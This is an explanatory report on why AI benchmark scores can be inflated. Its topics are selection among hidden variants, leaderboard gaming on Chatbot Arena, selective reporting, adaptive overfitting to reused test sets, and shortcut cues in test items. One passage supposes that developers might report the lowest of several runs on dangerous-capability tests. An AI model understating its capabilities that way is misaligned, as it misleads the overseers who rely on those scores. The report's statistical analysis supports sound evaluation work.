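A model may have an inflated score even without special preparation for a benchmark, because its developer may have tested several versions and published the best result. Choosing a version by its test score makes the choice depend on the test items, which breaks the second condition for a held-out test. This selection effect, also known as the winner's curse, biases the published score upward even when nobody cheats.

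### The bound for several models

Suppose a developer fixes k models before anyone draws the test items. The chance that at least one of the k scores is off by ε or more can't exceed the sum of the separate Hoeffding limits, 2k exp(−2nε²). Solving for ε as before gives a margin that holds for all k models at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ sqrt( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

Since the margin covers every model, it covers whichever one scores highest. With 500 items and δ = 0.05, the margin grows from 6.1 points for one model to 9.1 for 100 models and 11.4 for 10,000.

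### How far the best score overshoots

The bound is a near-worst case, and the average bias is smaller. Suppose 27 variants all have a true accuracy of 80%. Any one score is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the best of the 27 is almost always too high. If F(x) is the chance that one score is no higher than x, the chance that all k independent scores are no higher than x is F(x)^k. This is smaller than F(x), so the maximum tends to be higher than a single score.

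For scores that follow the normal curve, the average bias of the best one is

bias = e(k) × SE × sqrt(1 − ρ)

Here e(k) is the average maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors. The bias shrinks as ρ rises, because luck shared by all variants doesn't affect which one scores highest. For 27 variants, e(k) is about 2.0. The standard error of an 80% score on 500 items is 1.8 points, so the best score is on average 3.6 points too high if the errors are independent, and half that if ρ is 0.75.

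| Variants tested | Margin from the bound (points) | Average bias, independent errors | Average bias, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 27 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

A correlation of 0.75 is realistic for some families of models. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured average correlations of 0.66 to 0.86 between the overall scores of public models from the same family. But in one family they fine-tuned themselves, the typical correlation was only 0.46, which would leave a bias of 2.6 points.

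Testing many variants also has a benefit when some are better than others. If the variants' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, equal to the sampling error, the best of 27 independent scores is about 5.1 points above the family's average, with half of that gap due to higher true accuracy and half to luck.

The same formulas apply to 27 digit readers tested on the same images, so the selection effect also applies in full to frontier AI. The formulas are hard to apply because developers seldom publish k.

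### The winner's curse on public leaderboards

Sorting a public leaderboard is also selection, even if every developer submits just one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the resulting bias on SWE-bench Verified, where 173 entries had attempted the same 500 tasks. They drew 268 tasks at random, with repeats, ranked the entries on those tasks, and noted how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and multiplied the average by sqrt(268/500), because luck affects scores less on 500 tasks than on 268.

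The two tied leaders had scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered them to 78.3%. That 0.9-point correction is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

To check the correction, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winning scores were off by 2.4 points on average before correction and by 0.7 after. These errors are larger than those on a full leaderboard because each half has fewer tasks. The method corrects only for selection among leaderboard entries, so variants that a developer tested privately would add further bias.

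### The Leaderboard Illusion

Private testing became a public controversy in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The strengths β are then rescaled, so that a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes.

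Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, assembled records of 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The public records left out private tests, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten to Google. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the image leaderboard. Some attributions may be wrong because they rely on the models' own answers.

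The researchers then simulated a provider that tests many variants and publishes only the best. The main text of the May 2025 version reports a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, while a summary in the same paper reports about 100 points for ten. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because only the weaker family's developer could choose among several variants.

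They also submitted models of their own. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, each with an interval of roughly ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about one time in four. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is harder to explain by chance, so part of it was probably a real difference in how much voters liked the answers.

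Singh and colleagues never saw the ratings of Meta's private variants, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to select among them, but not how many points selection added to Llama 4's rating.

Their other main complaint was about access to data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, and companies that test private variants collect more. When the researchers went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. This data can help a model win later votes, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the next month.

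"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated the benefit of training on Arena data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% of it. The test was ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%, a relative gain of 112%. This is training on the test task, and the gain didn't carry over to MMLU, where the model's score fell slightly.

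### The operators' reply and what survives it

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected most of the findings. The operators said any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that Cohere, where many of the researchers worked, had tested nine since January. They put the bias from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes come in. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the original simulation had mixed sampling luck with real differences between variants, and argued that finding the best variant is part of what a benchmark is for.

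The operators are right about the size of the bias. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would be rated about 14 points too high. Luck alone can't explain the simulated gains of 50 or 100 points at that number of votes. But with only 1,000 votes, the best of 27 would be rated about 22 points too high.

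New votes remove the bias if the site calculates the rating from them alone. Pooling them with the old votes only reduces it. For example, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would cut an 11-point bias to about 7 points.

The two sides disagree less about the data than it seems. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. In the May version of the paper, the lower figure (now 8.9%) covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's number. LMArena also noted that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the 112% gain is weak evidence about ratings on the live site.

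Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. It also commits Arena to publishing a list of retired models, which addresses the complaint that 205 of the 243 models had dropped out of use while only 47 were officially listed as retired. A provider that previews a named model must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release.

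That last rule addresses a separate problem with Llama 4. Meta's high-ranking entry was a modified version that Meta had not released. When the site tested the public version of Llama 4 Maverick, it placed behind older models such as GPT-4o, according to Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model*.

The criticism about disclosure still applies. Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every variant's score and to limit private testing, for example to three variants at a time. The 2026 policy still lets providers test multiple variants, states no limit, and gives them the results privately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of the policy, has the same rules. The site still shares conversations from private tests with the providers, so those who test more variants get more data.

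### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders rarely know k, so Yang and Chen ask how large it could be before a published lead stops being significant. With one variant, a lead must exceed 1.64 standard errors to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 27, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of variants, raises the threshold to 2.90 standard errors. This correction is valid for any correlation between variants, but it is stricter than necessary when they are similar.

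On an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models, the first-place lead was 2.61 standard errors. This lead remains significant with up to 11 hidden variants under the Bonferroni correction. Allowing for correlations like those Yang and Chen measured raises that limit to between 13 and 17, so the lead would not be significant with 27. Even without any correction for selection, 391 of the 394 comparisons between neighbouring models on that leaderboard were not significant.

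### Selection by omission

A developer also chooses which benchmarks, settings and competing models to include in a release. Suppose two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and on each one the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. By chance, each model will lead on ten benchmarks on average, with a mean lead of 1.4 points. Either developer could then publish a table showing only its ten wins, and every number in it would be correct. This is the file-drawer problem, known from scientific journals, where studies that find no effect tend to stay unpublished.

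Choosing a different variant for each benchmark inflates scores more than choosing one variant for all of them. With 27 equally good variants and ten benchmarks of 500 items each, picking one variant by its average score inflates that average by about 1.1 points if all errors are independent. Picking the best variant separately for each benchmark inflates every score by 3.6 points, and no single model achieved all the published scores. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 team had done this and that the results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reported.

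Evaluation settings offer more chances to select a favorable score. If a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across 500 items, its score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.8 points, and the best of five runs is, on average, about 2.1 points above the model's mean score. A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the lowest of five runs is below the mean by the same amount on average.

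Readers can easily spot a missing score, but it is hard to tell why it is missing. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500. Leading models had already scored above 90% on MMLU, so the developers may have dropped both benchmarks because the scores no longer separate the best models. Cost or strategy could also explain the gaps.

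A systematic count needs a list of benchmarks that doesn't come from the developer under review. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) checked the official documents of four Chinese models against a list of 19 benchmarks. It recorded separately any benchmark that appeared only in tests of a base model or a smaller trial model, because those results can't replace a score for the finished product. The list can also come from rivals' reports. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks in five developers' headline tables and kept those that at least two had used. A reader could build a list the same way and ask why a new release omits some of the benchmarks on it.

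It is less clear whether omission distorts the overall picture of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models on a common capability scale, compared estimates from nine benchmarks that developers were thought to optimise for with estimates from ten others. If developers were gaming the first group or reporting it selectively, models should have looked more capable on it. The difference was not statistically significant, though a comparison of 19 benchmarks could miss a modest effect.

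### Limiting the bias

Clinical researchers guard against selective reporting by pre-registering their studies. An AI developer could name the model version, harness, budget, benchmarks and rivals before testing, then publish every result. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that developers testing for chemical and biological risk state what evidence would have led them to a different conclusion. Such a statement is more convincing if the developer publishes it before seeing the scores.

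If developers disclose the number of variants, readers can calculate the wider margin themselves. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators also ask for a record of how the developer fixed the set of variants before seeing any benchmark results. The count alone isn't enough, because the formulas don't cover variants that the developer designed in response to earlier scores.

The most direct remedy is to choose the best variant on one set of items and score it on another. The second score has no selection bias, so the bound for a single model applies to it. With 27 variants and 500 items, keeping half the items for the final test gives a margin of 8.6 points, about the same as the 8.4 points from using all 500 with the wider bound for 27 variants. With the split, though, a reader doesn't need to know how many variants the developer tried.

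## Judging whether repeated use has made a test set unreliable

The corrections for picking the best of many variants assume that every variant existed before anyone saw a score. Developers seldom work that way. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning a model's settings directly on the test set as common practice. When earlier scores guide later models, the resulting bias is called adaptive overfitting, and the bound for models fixed in advance doesn't cover it.

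### How feedback can inflate a score

Blum and Hardt demonstrated the danger by simulating a competition with an entrant who knew nothing about the task. The competition had 12,000 items with yes-or-no answers, and the public leaderboard used 4,000 of them. The entrant submitted lists of random answers, saw each list's score, and kept the lists that scored above 50%. The entrant then submitted a final list with the majority answer among those lists for each item.

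Suppose the entrant submits 400 random lists. Their scores average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The 200 or so lists that score above 50% average about 50.6%, by luck. Each of these is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any leaderboard item, and a vote among them combines these small advantages. The final list scores about 57% on the leaderboard and 50% on the other 8,000 items.

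The bias of the vote grows roughly as sqrt(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of leaderboard items. Without feedback, the error grows only as sqrt(log k / n). With 4,000 items, the difference in points is:

| Random lists submitted | Majority vote, above 50% | Best single list, above 50% | Margin for that many models fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
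| 400 | 7.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 1,600 | 13.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

Four times as many submissions roughly double the bias of the vote but hardly change the other two columns.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the leaderboard shows an entrant a new score, rounded, only if the submission beats the entrant's previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. In a version that needs no preset margin, the improvement must exceed one standard error of the paired difference. If that standard error is 1.1 points and the entrant's best score so far is 80%, an entrant whose next model gets 81% sees 80% again.

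This works because a score can't rise above 100%. With a margin of one point, the Ladder can release only about 100 new scores, however many models the entrant submits. That limits how many different models the feedback could lead to, so the bound for several fixed models can cover them all. The majority vote also has far fewer lists to combine. Of 400 random lists, only about seven would set a new record, so the entrant learns of about seven lucky lists instead of 200.

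The Ladder's worst-case error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3), where n is the number of test items, so halving it takes eight times as many items, compared with four times for a single fixed model. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the rate to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness, so halving the error takes just under six times as many items. An entrant with several accounts can also collect more feedback. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

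*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) describes a more general method for a lay audience. The algorithm, called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), compares a model's accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst gets the training figure and learns almost nothing about the held-out items. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-out figure with random noise added, and the answer uses up part of a fixed budget. The number of permitted uses grows roughly as the square of the number of held-out items, so doubling the test set allows about four times as many.

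The Ladder and Thresholdout both need someone to keep the answers hidden and control the feedback. Neither works for most public benchmarks, because developers can download them with their answers and run them as often as they like. NIST's programme of testing models on hidden data could use the Ladder. Thresholdout also needs the training data, which developers of closed models don't share.

### New test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

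If repeated use did as much harm in practice as it can in theory, image benchmarks should have become unreliable long ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two that had been used heavily for almost a decade: CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger images in 1,000 classes. They built a new test set for each by drawing images from the same sources and repeating the original labelling procedure, then retested models from that whole period.

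Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss amounted to about five years of progress. But the models kept almost the same order:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
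| CIFAR-10: cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Recht and colleagues divide such a drop into three parts: adaptive overfitting to the old items, a difference in difficulty between the two sets, and chance. Chance accounts for only about a point. To separate the other two, they compared earlier models with later ones, which had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images. If adaptive overfitting were the cause, the later models' gains should have been smaller on the new set. Instead, each point gained on the old test corresponded to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set.

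A harder test can produce this pattern without any overfitting. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues offer, each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and accuracy follows the normal curve. A uniformly harder test then lowers every score by the same amount on the scale of that curve:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − v

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the standard normal curve, and v is the added difficulty. Setting v to 0.47 for CIFAR-10 and 0.34 for ImageNet reproduces all six new scores in the table to within about a point, which leaves little for growing overfitting to explain. However, a loss of accuracy that affected all models equally would look the same as added difficulty, and Recht and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule it out.

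The researchers traced the difficulty to the human labelling. Workers had judged whether each candidate image showed a given object, and the share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. When the researchers chose ImageNet images with an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the original test set's 0.71, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original. When the average was 0.93, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original.

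Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a bias in the matching. A frequency based on a few workers' answers is noisy, so two images with the same measured frequency may differ in how recognisable they are. After the researchers measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could plausibly have added at most that much on average, within the margin of error, and other differences between the two sets may explain some of it.

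MNIST, the digit reader's benchmark, has passed a similar check. Its makers originally prepared 60,000 test digits, but most researchers used only 10,000. Two researchers recovered the other 50,000 in 2019, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) reports that they observed no overfitting.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

A new replica of a test set may be harder or easier than the original, but the two parts of a randomly split test set differ only by chance. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits its test sets this way. Entrants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part decides the winner. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores across 120 competitions in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*.

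They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In nearly all of them, public and private scores rose together and stayed close. The competition with the most submissions had 35,247, and about 249,000 public test items. If a single entrant had used that many submissions to run Blum and Hardt's attack on yes-or-no answers, the public score would have been about 8 points too high. Instead, the two scores were almost identical, even among the top tenth of submissions.

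In some other competitions, the best submissions showed signs of overfitting, but the effect was usually less than one point. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had a non-random split, another drew its data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of at most about 200 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting.

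A reused test set can still be unreliable for small decisions even when it is reliable for large ones. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) examines a competition entry whose makers had used the public leaderboard to choose among corrections. Their large decisions held up on the private data, but their small ones did not. They estimated that a public improvement of 0.003 pointed in the right direction only 60% to 70% of the time.

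### Why the damage was small

One explanation is that models make similar mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared pairs of models from a set of 66 ImageNet models and measured how often both were right or both were wrong on the same image. On average, this happened on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. For two models with the average ImageNet accuracy of 75.6%, 85% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which reduces the bias from picking the best of many models by about a third.

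This explanation seems to hold for language models too. Wang finds that the paired standard error is often about as large as a single model's, which implies a correlation of about 0.5 between two models' results. But similarity between models can't make up for a small test. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 images are enough to measure the accuracy of 257,397 models to within one percentage point if the models are fixed in advance, and that similarity raises this number about fourfold. With 500 items, the margin for the same number of models would be about 10 points.

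Having many possible answers also protects a test set. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only one time in 1,000 on ImageNet, so the score of a random list of guesses reveals much less. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that with m classes, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the answers needs at least about m times as many submissions to reach the same bias. Their best attack on ImageNet started from a good classifier and chose only between its two most likely answers for each image. It gained about 3 points after 5,000 submissions, while the majority vote would have gained about 7 on a yes-or-no test of the same size.

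For frontier systems, this protection depends on the benchmark. MMLU's questions have only four options, while a coding task has countless possible answers and random guesses almost never pass its tests. But having many possible answers offers little protection if the developer has the correct ones and can look at the items its model fails.

Researchers' publishing habits may also have helped. Under what *Datasets* calls the leaderboard principle, researchers publish a model only if it clearly beats the best so far, so most failed attempts never influence anyone else's work. *Datasets* therefore compares the field as a whole to a Ladder.

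Frontier developers see more than one overall score. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that report several tasks at once. On these leaderboards, a model can be worth reporting without being the best overall if no earlier model beats it on every task. Among 400 random lists, about seven would set a record on a single score. With five independent tasks, there would be about 154 lists that no earlier list beats on all five, so nearly 40% of the submissions would reveal something new.

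The paper describes controlled attacks that exploited such feedback, using results from four language-model benchmarks. The attacks made the best scores unreliable and could lead to the wrong choice of best model, even when the leaderboard showed only unbeaten results. The paper leaves open whether ordinary development, without deliberate attacks, would do the same harm.

Another explanation is based on how much the developer has learned from the test. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure this by how much information is needed to explain the model to an expert who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set. If a short description is enough, the test can't have shaped the model much.

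This argument applies to any kind of model, and it gives a usable margin if the developer counts the decisions made using the test set. Suppose a team makes 20 either-or decisions, each time keeping the option that scores better on the same 500 items. Those decisions could lead to 2²⁰, or about a million, final models. The bound for a million fixed models gives a margin of 13.2 points, compared with 8.5 for five decisions and 6.1 for none. The true bias is probably much smaller, but with 500 items the bound can't rule out a large bias after 20 decisions.

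### Rankings and fixed training sets

In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt writes that model rankings in the ImageNet era carried over from one dataset to another, but accuracy figures did not, even when the datasets were similar. Hardt therefore regards rankings, not scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks.

The strongest evidence comes from ImageNot, a dataset built to differ from ImageNet in everything but its size and number of classes. Its makers chose images from a noisy web crawl by how well the surrounding captions matched each class. They then trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by a similar relative amount.

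Every design in that experiment had the same training data, so the ranking compared methods. Repeating the experiment for frontier systems would mean retraining each developer's system on a common dataset, which no outsider can do. Hardt argues that uncontrolled training data and the unequal preparation that comes with it now threaten the rankings themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* concludes that even public base models may not offer a clean starting point.

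Hardt's other concern is that current benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, and the leaderboard orders models by their average rank. A leads with an average of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weak models are then added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A drops to fourth on that task and its average becomes 2.0. B now leads, although neither model's answers have changed. Averaging raw scores avoids this problem but gives more weight to tasks on which scores vary widely.

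### Public and private splits for current models

Some recent benchmarks keep part of their items private, which allows a check like the one on Kaggle. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, compared 47 model configurations on its public and private items. The two sets of ability estimates correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public items. The typical gap was well below the standard error.

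*NitiBench+* (2026), which tests knowledge of Thai law, found even smaller differences. Thirteen models' scores on the split meant for release and on the held-out split differed by 0.05 points on average and 0.16 at most. The rank correlation was between 0.97 and 0.99. But these comparisons date from the benchmarks' introduction, before developers had much chance to tune models on the public items, so they provide little evidence about the effect of years of reuse. They are good evidence that the splits are equally hard, and a useful baseline for later checks.

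Larger gaps appeared on *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools on 500 public and 500 private tasks. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public tasks than on the private ones. OpenAI's models averaged 8.4 points higher on the public tasks, Google's 5.2, Anthropic's 4.8 and open-source models 3.8. *MCP-Atlas* treats the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination.

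That caution is justified. For a model that solves 60% of the tasks, the difference in score between two random halves of 500 tasks each has a standard error of 3.1 points. Nearly all the models did better on the public half, so it may just be easier. Comparing providers removes any difference in difficulty that affects all models equally, but this comparison is noisy too. If two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between their gaps across the two halves also has a standard error of about 3.1 points. The 3.6-point difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's average gaps could therefore be due to chance, although averaging over several models makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

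Even a gap too large to be chance would not show that adaptive overfitting caused it. On ImageNet, researchers trained models on a fixed set of images and used the test set to compare the results, but a current model may also have trained on the public items, as with the models that did worse on GSM1k. A small gap is easier to interpret because it is evidence against both leakage and adaptive overfitting, if the two halves are equally hard and developers haven't repeatedly received scores on the private half.

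### How much of the reassurance carries over

The warning about adaptive overfitting carries over to AI evaluation because the mathematics applies to any model whose developer uses earlier scores. However, the evidence that the harm is usually small comes from image classifiers and Kaggle entries, many of which used tabular data. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, John Miller (2022) extended this evidence to language by replicating SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and again found no overfitting from reuse. Each of these studies involved a common training set.

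The finding that carries over best is that repeated scoring alone seldom does much damage to a large test set. But many frontier benchmarks have far fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks and DeepSWE has 113. The worst-case bias depends on the number of scores divided by the number of test items, so 50 scores on a 500-item test create as much room for overfitting as 5,000 scores on ImageNet.

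Frontier developers can also respond to a low score by adding thousands of training examples of the kind of question their model got wrong. ImageNet competitors could change a model's design or settings but had to keep the same training images. Adding such examples is training on the test task, guided by the test results, and a private split won't expose it.

The best check for overfitting to particular items is to measure the gap between public and private scores when a benchmark is released and again for later models. Comparing the gaps cancels out any constant difference in difficulty, so a growing gap suggests that the public items are becoming unreliable. With 500 tasks in each half, as on MCP-Atlas, the gap would have to be about 6 points larger for one newer model than for one older model before chance became an unlikely explanation.

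## Checking the answer key and the shortcuts it rewards

A model can do well on unseen items because something in them gives the answer away. It can also lose credit for correct answers because the answer key is wrong. Checks for leakage, tuning and selection would miss both faults, so someone has to examine the items and the grader.

### Hiding part of the question

The classifier that told tanks apart by the weather used a shortcut, a cue that lets a model earn credit on a benchmark without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that work on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions, such as real use. A held-out set usually contains the same cues, so a better check is to hide the part of each item that a model should need to answer it. If a model still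 scores well above chance, the rest of the item contains clues to the answer.

The classic example comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers had written the second sentences. In one example, the first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The second sentence written to follow from it mentions "at least three people", the neutral one says she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction says she is not taking money. Many workers similarly used vague numbers in sentences that followed from the first, purposes in neutral ones and negation in contradictions. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple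 classifier on the second sentences alone. It correctly labelled 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of another benchmark, MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

The strongest full model tested scored 86.5% on SNLI. It got 93.4% of the items that the simple classifier solved right, and 72.7% of the rest. But the 72.7% is not a reliable estimate of the model's ability, because removing the easy items creates new cues. For instance, if the test no longer includes contradictions containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

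In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) ran a similar audit on a popular collection of real and fake news, where published classifiers score above 98%. The real articles all came from one news agency and the fake ones from other outlets. A classifier that saw only each article's subject label, such as "worldnews", separated the two perfectly. Removing that label, the agency's name and duplicate articles hardly lowered the scores of models that read the text, because the real and fake articles differed in writing style throughout. On a separate collection of short political claims, the models rated a false claim more likely to be fake than a true one only 54% to 57% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The switch from long articles to short claims may explain part of that drop.

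### Current models with only the answer options

For multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual check is to show a model the options without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model to do this and tested it on held-out items:

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
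|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| MMMU-Pro (image hidden too) | 10% | 51% |

MMLU-Pro gives ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, to make the test harder. A language model wrote the extra wrong options, which seem to have made the right one easier to pick out. These results show that the clues exist, but they don't show that frontier models use them. The same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues prompted it without the special training.

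A model can also use the options legitimately. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Choosing the can because it is the only drink is a shortcut. But a model might infer from the other three, which don't degrade, that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested 12 models in 36 model-benchmark combinations. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy in 27 of the combinations when the models were given the question, but in only 15 when they were given just the options.

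Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested whether a benchmark's makers can filter out questions that models can answer from the options alone. The benchmark contains 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, in eight random orders, and removed every question it got right at least five times. Haiku scored 20.4% on the 8,128 remaining questions, below the 25% expected by chance. Given only the options, GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of them right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 49.3%.

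A score above 25% on this test is not enough to show that a model reads the options, because models favour certain positions. Ovcharov calculates what such a habit would earn by itself:

habit = Σ qⱼ × gⱼ

Here qⱼ is how often the model picks position j, and gⱼ is how often the right answer is there. Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, and A was the right answer to 29% of the questions. Picking positions at the model's usual rates, regardless of content, would score 28.7%, nearly all of its actual 29.2%. The same calculation for GPT-5.6 gives 25.0%, so the other 26.5 points of its score came from the content of the options.

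The questions had been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorised them. To test this, Ovcharov hid one wrong option and asked the models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those questions from the options alone. The intervals are too wide to exclude a modest effect of memory, though. Another explanation is that the options are complete statements of law, so a model that knows Ukrainian law can recognise the true one. If so, part of the 26.5 points reflects knowledge the examination is supposed to test.

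Image benchmarks allow the same check. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models on six image and video benchmarks without the images and without telling the models they were missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. This ratio includes lucky guesses. For example, a model that scores 60% with images and 45% without keeps 75% of its accuracy, but if guessing would score 25%, it keeps only 20 of its 35 points above chance, or 57%.

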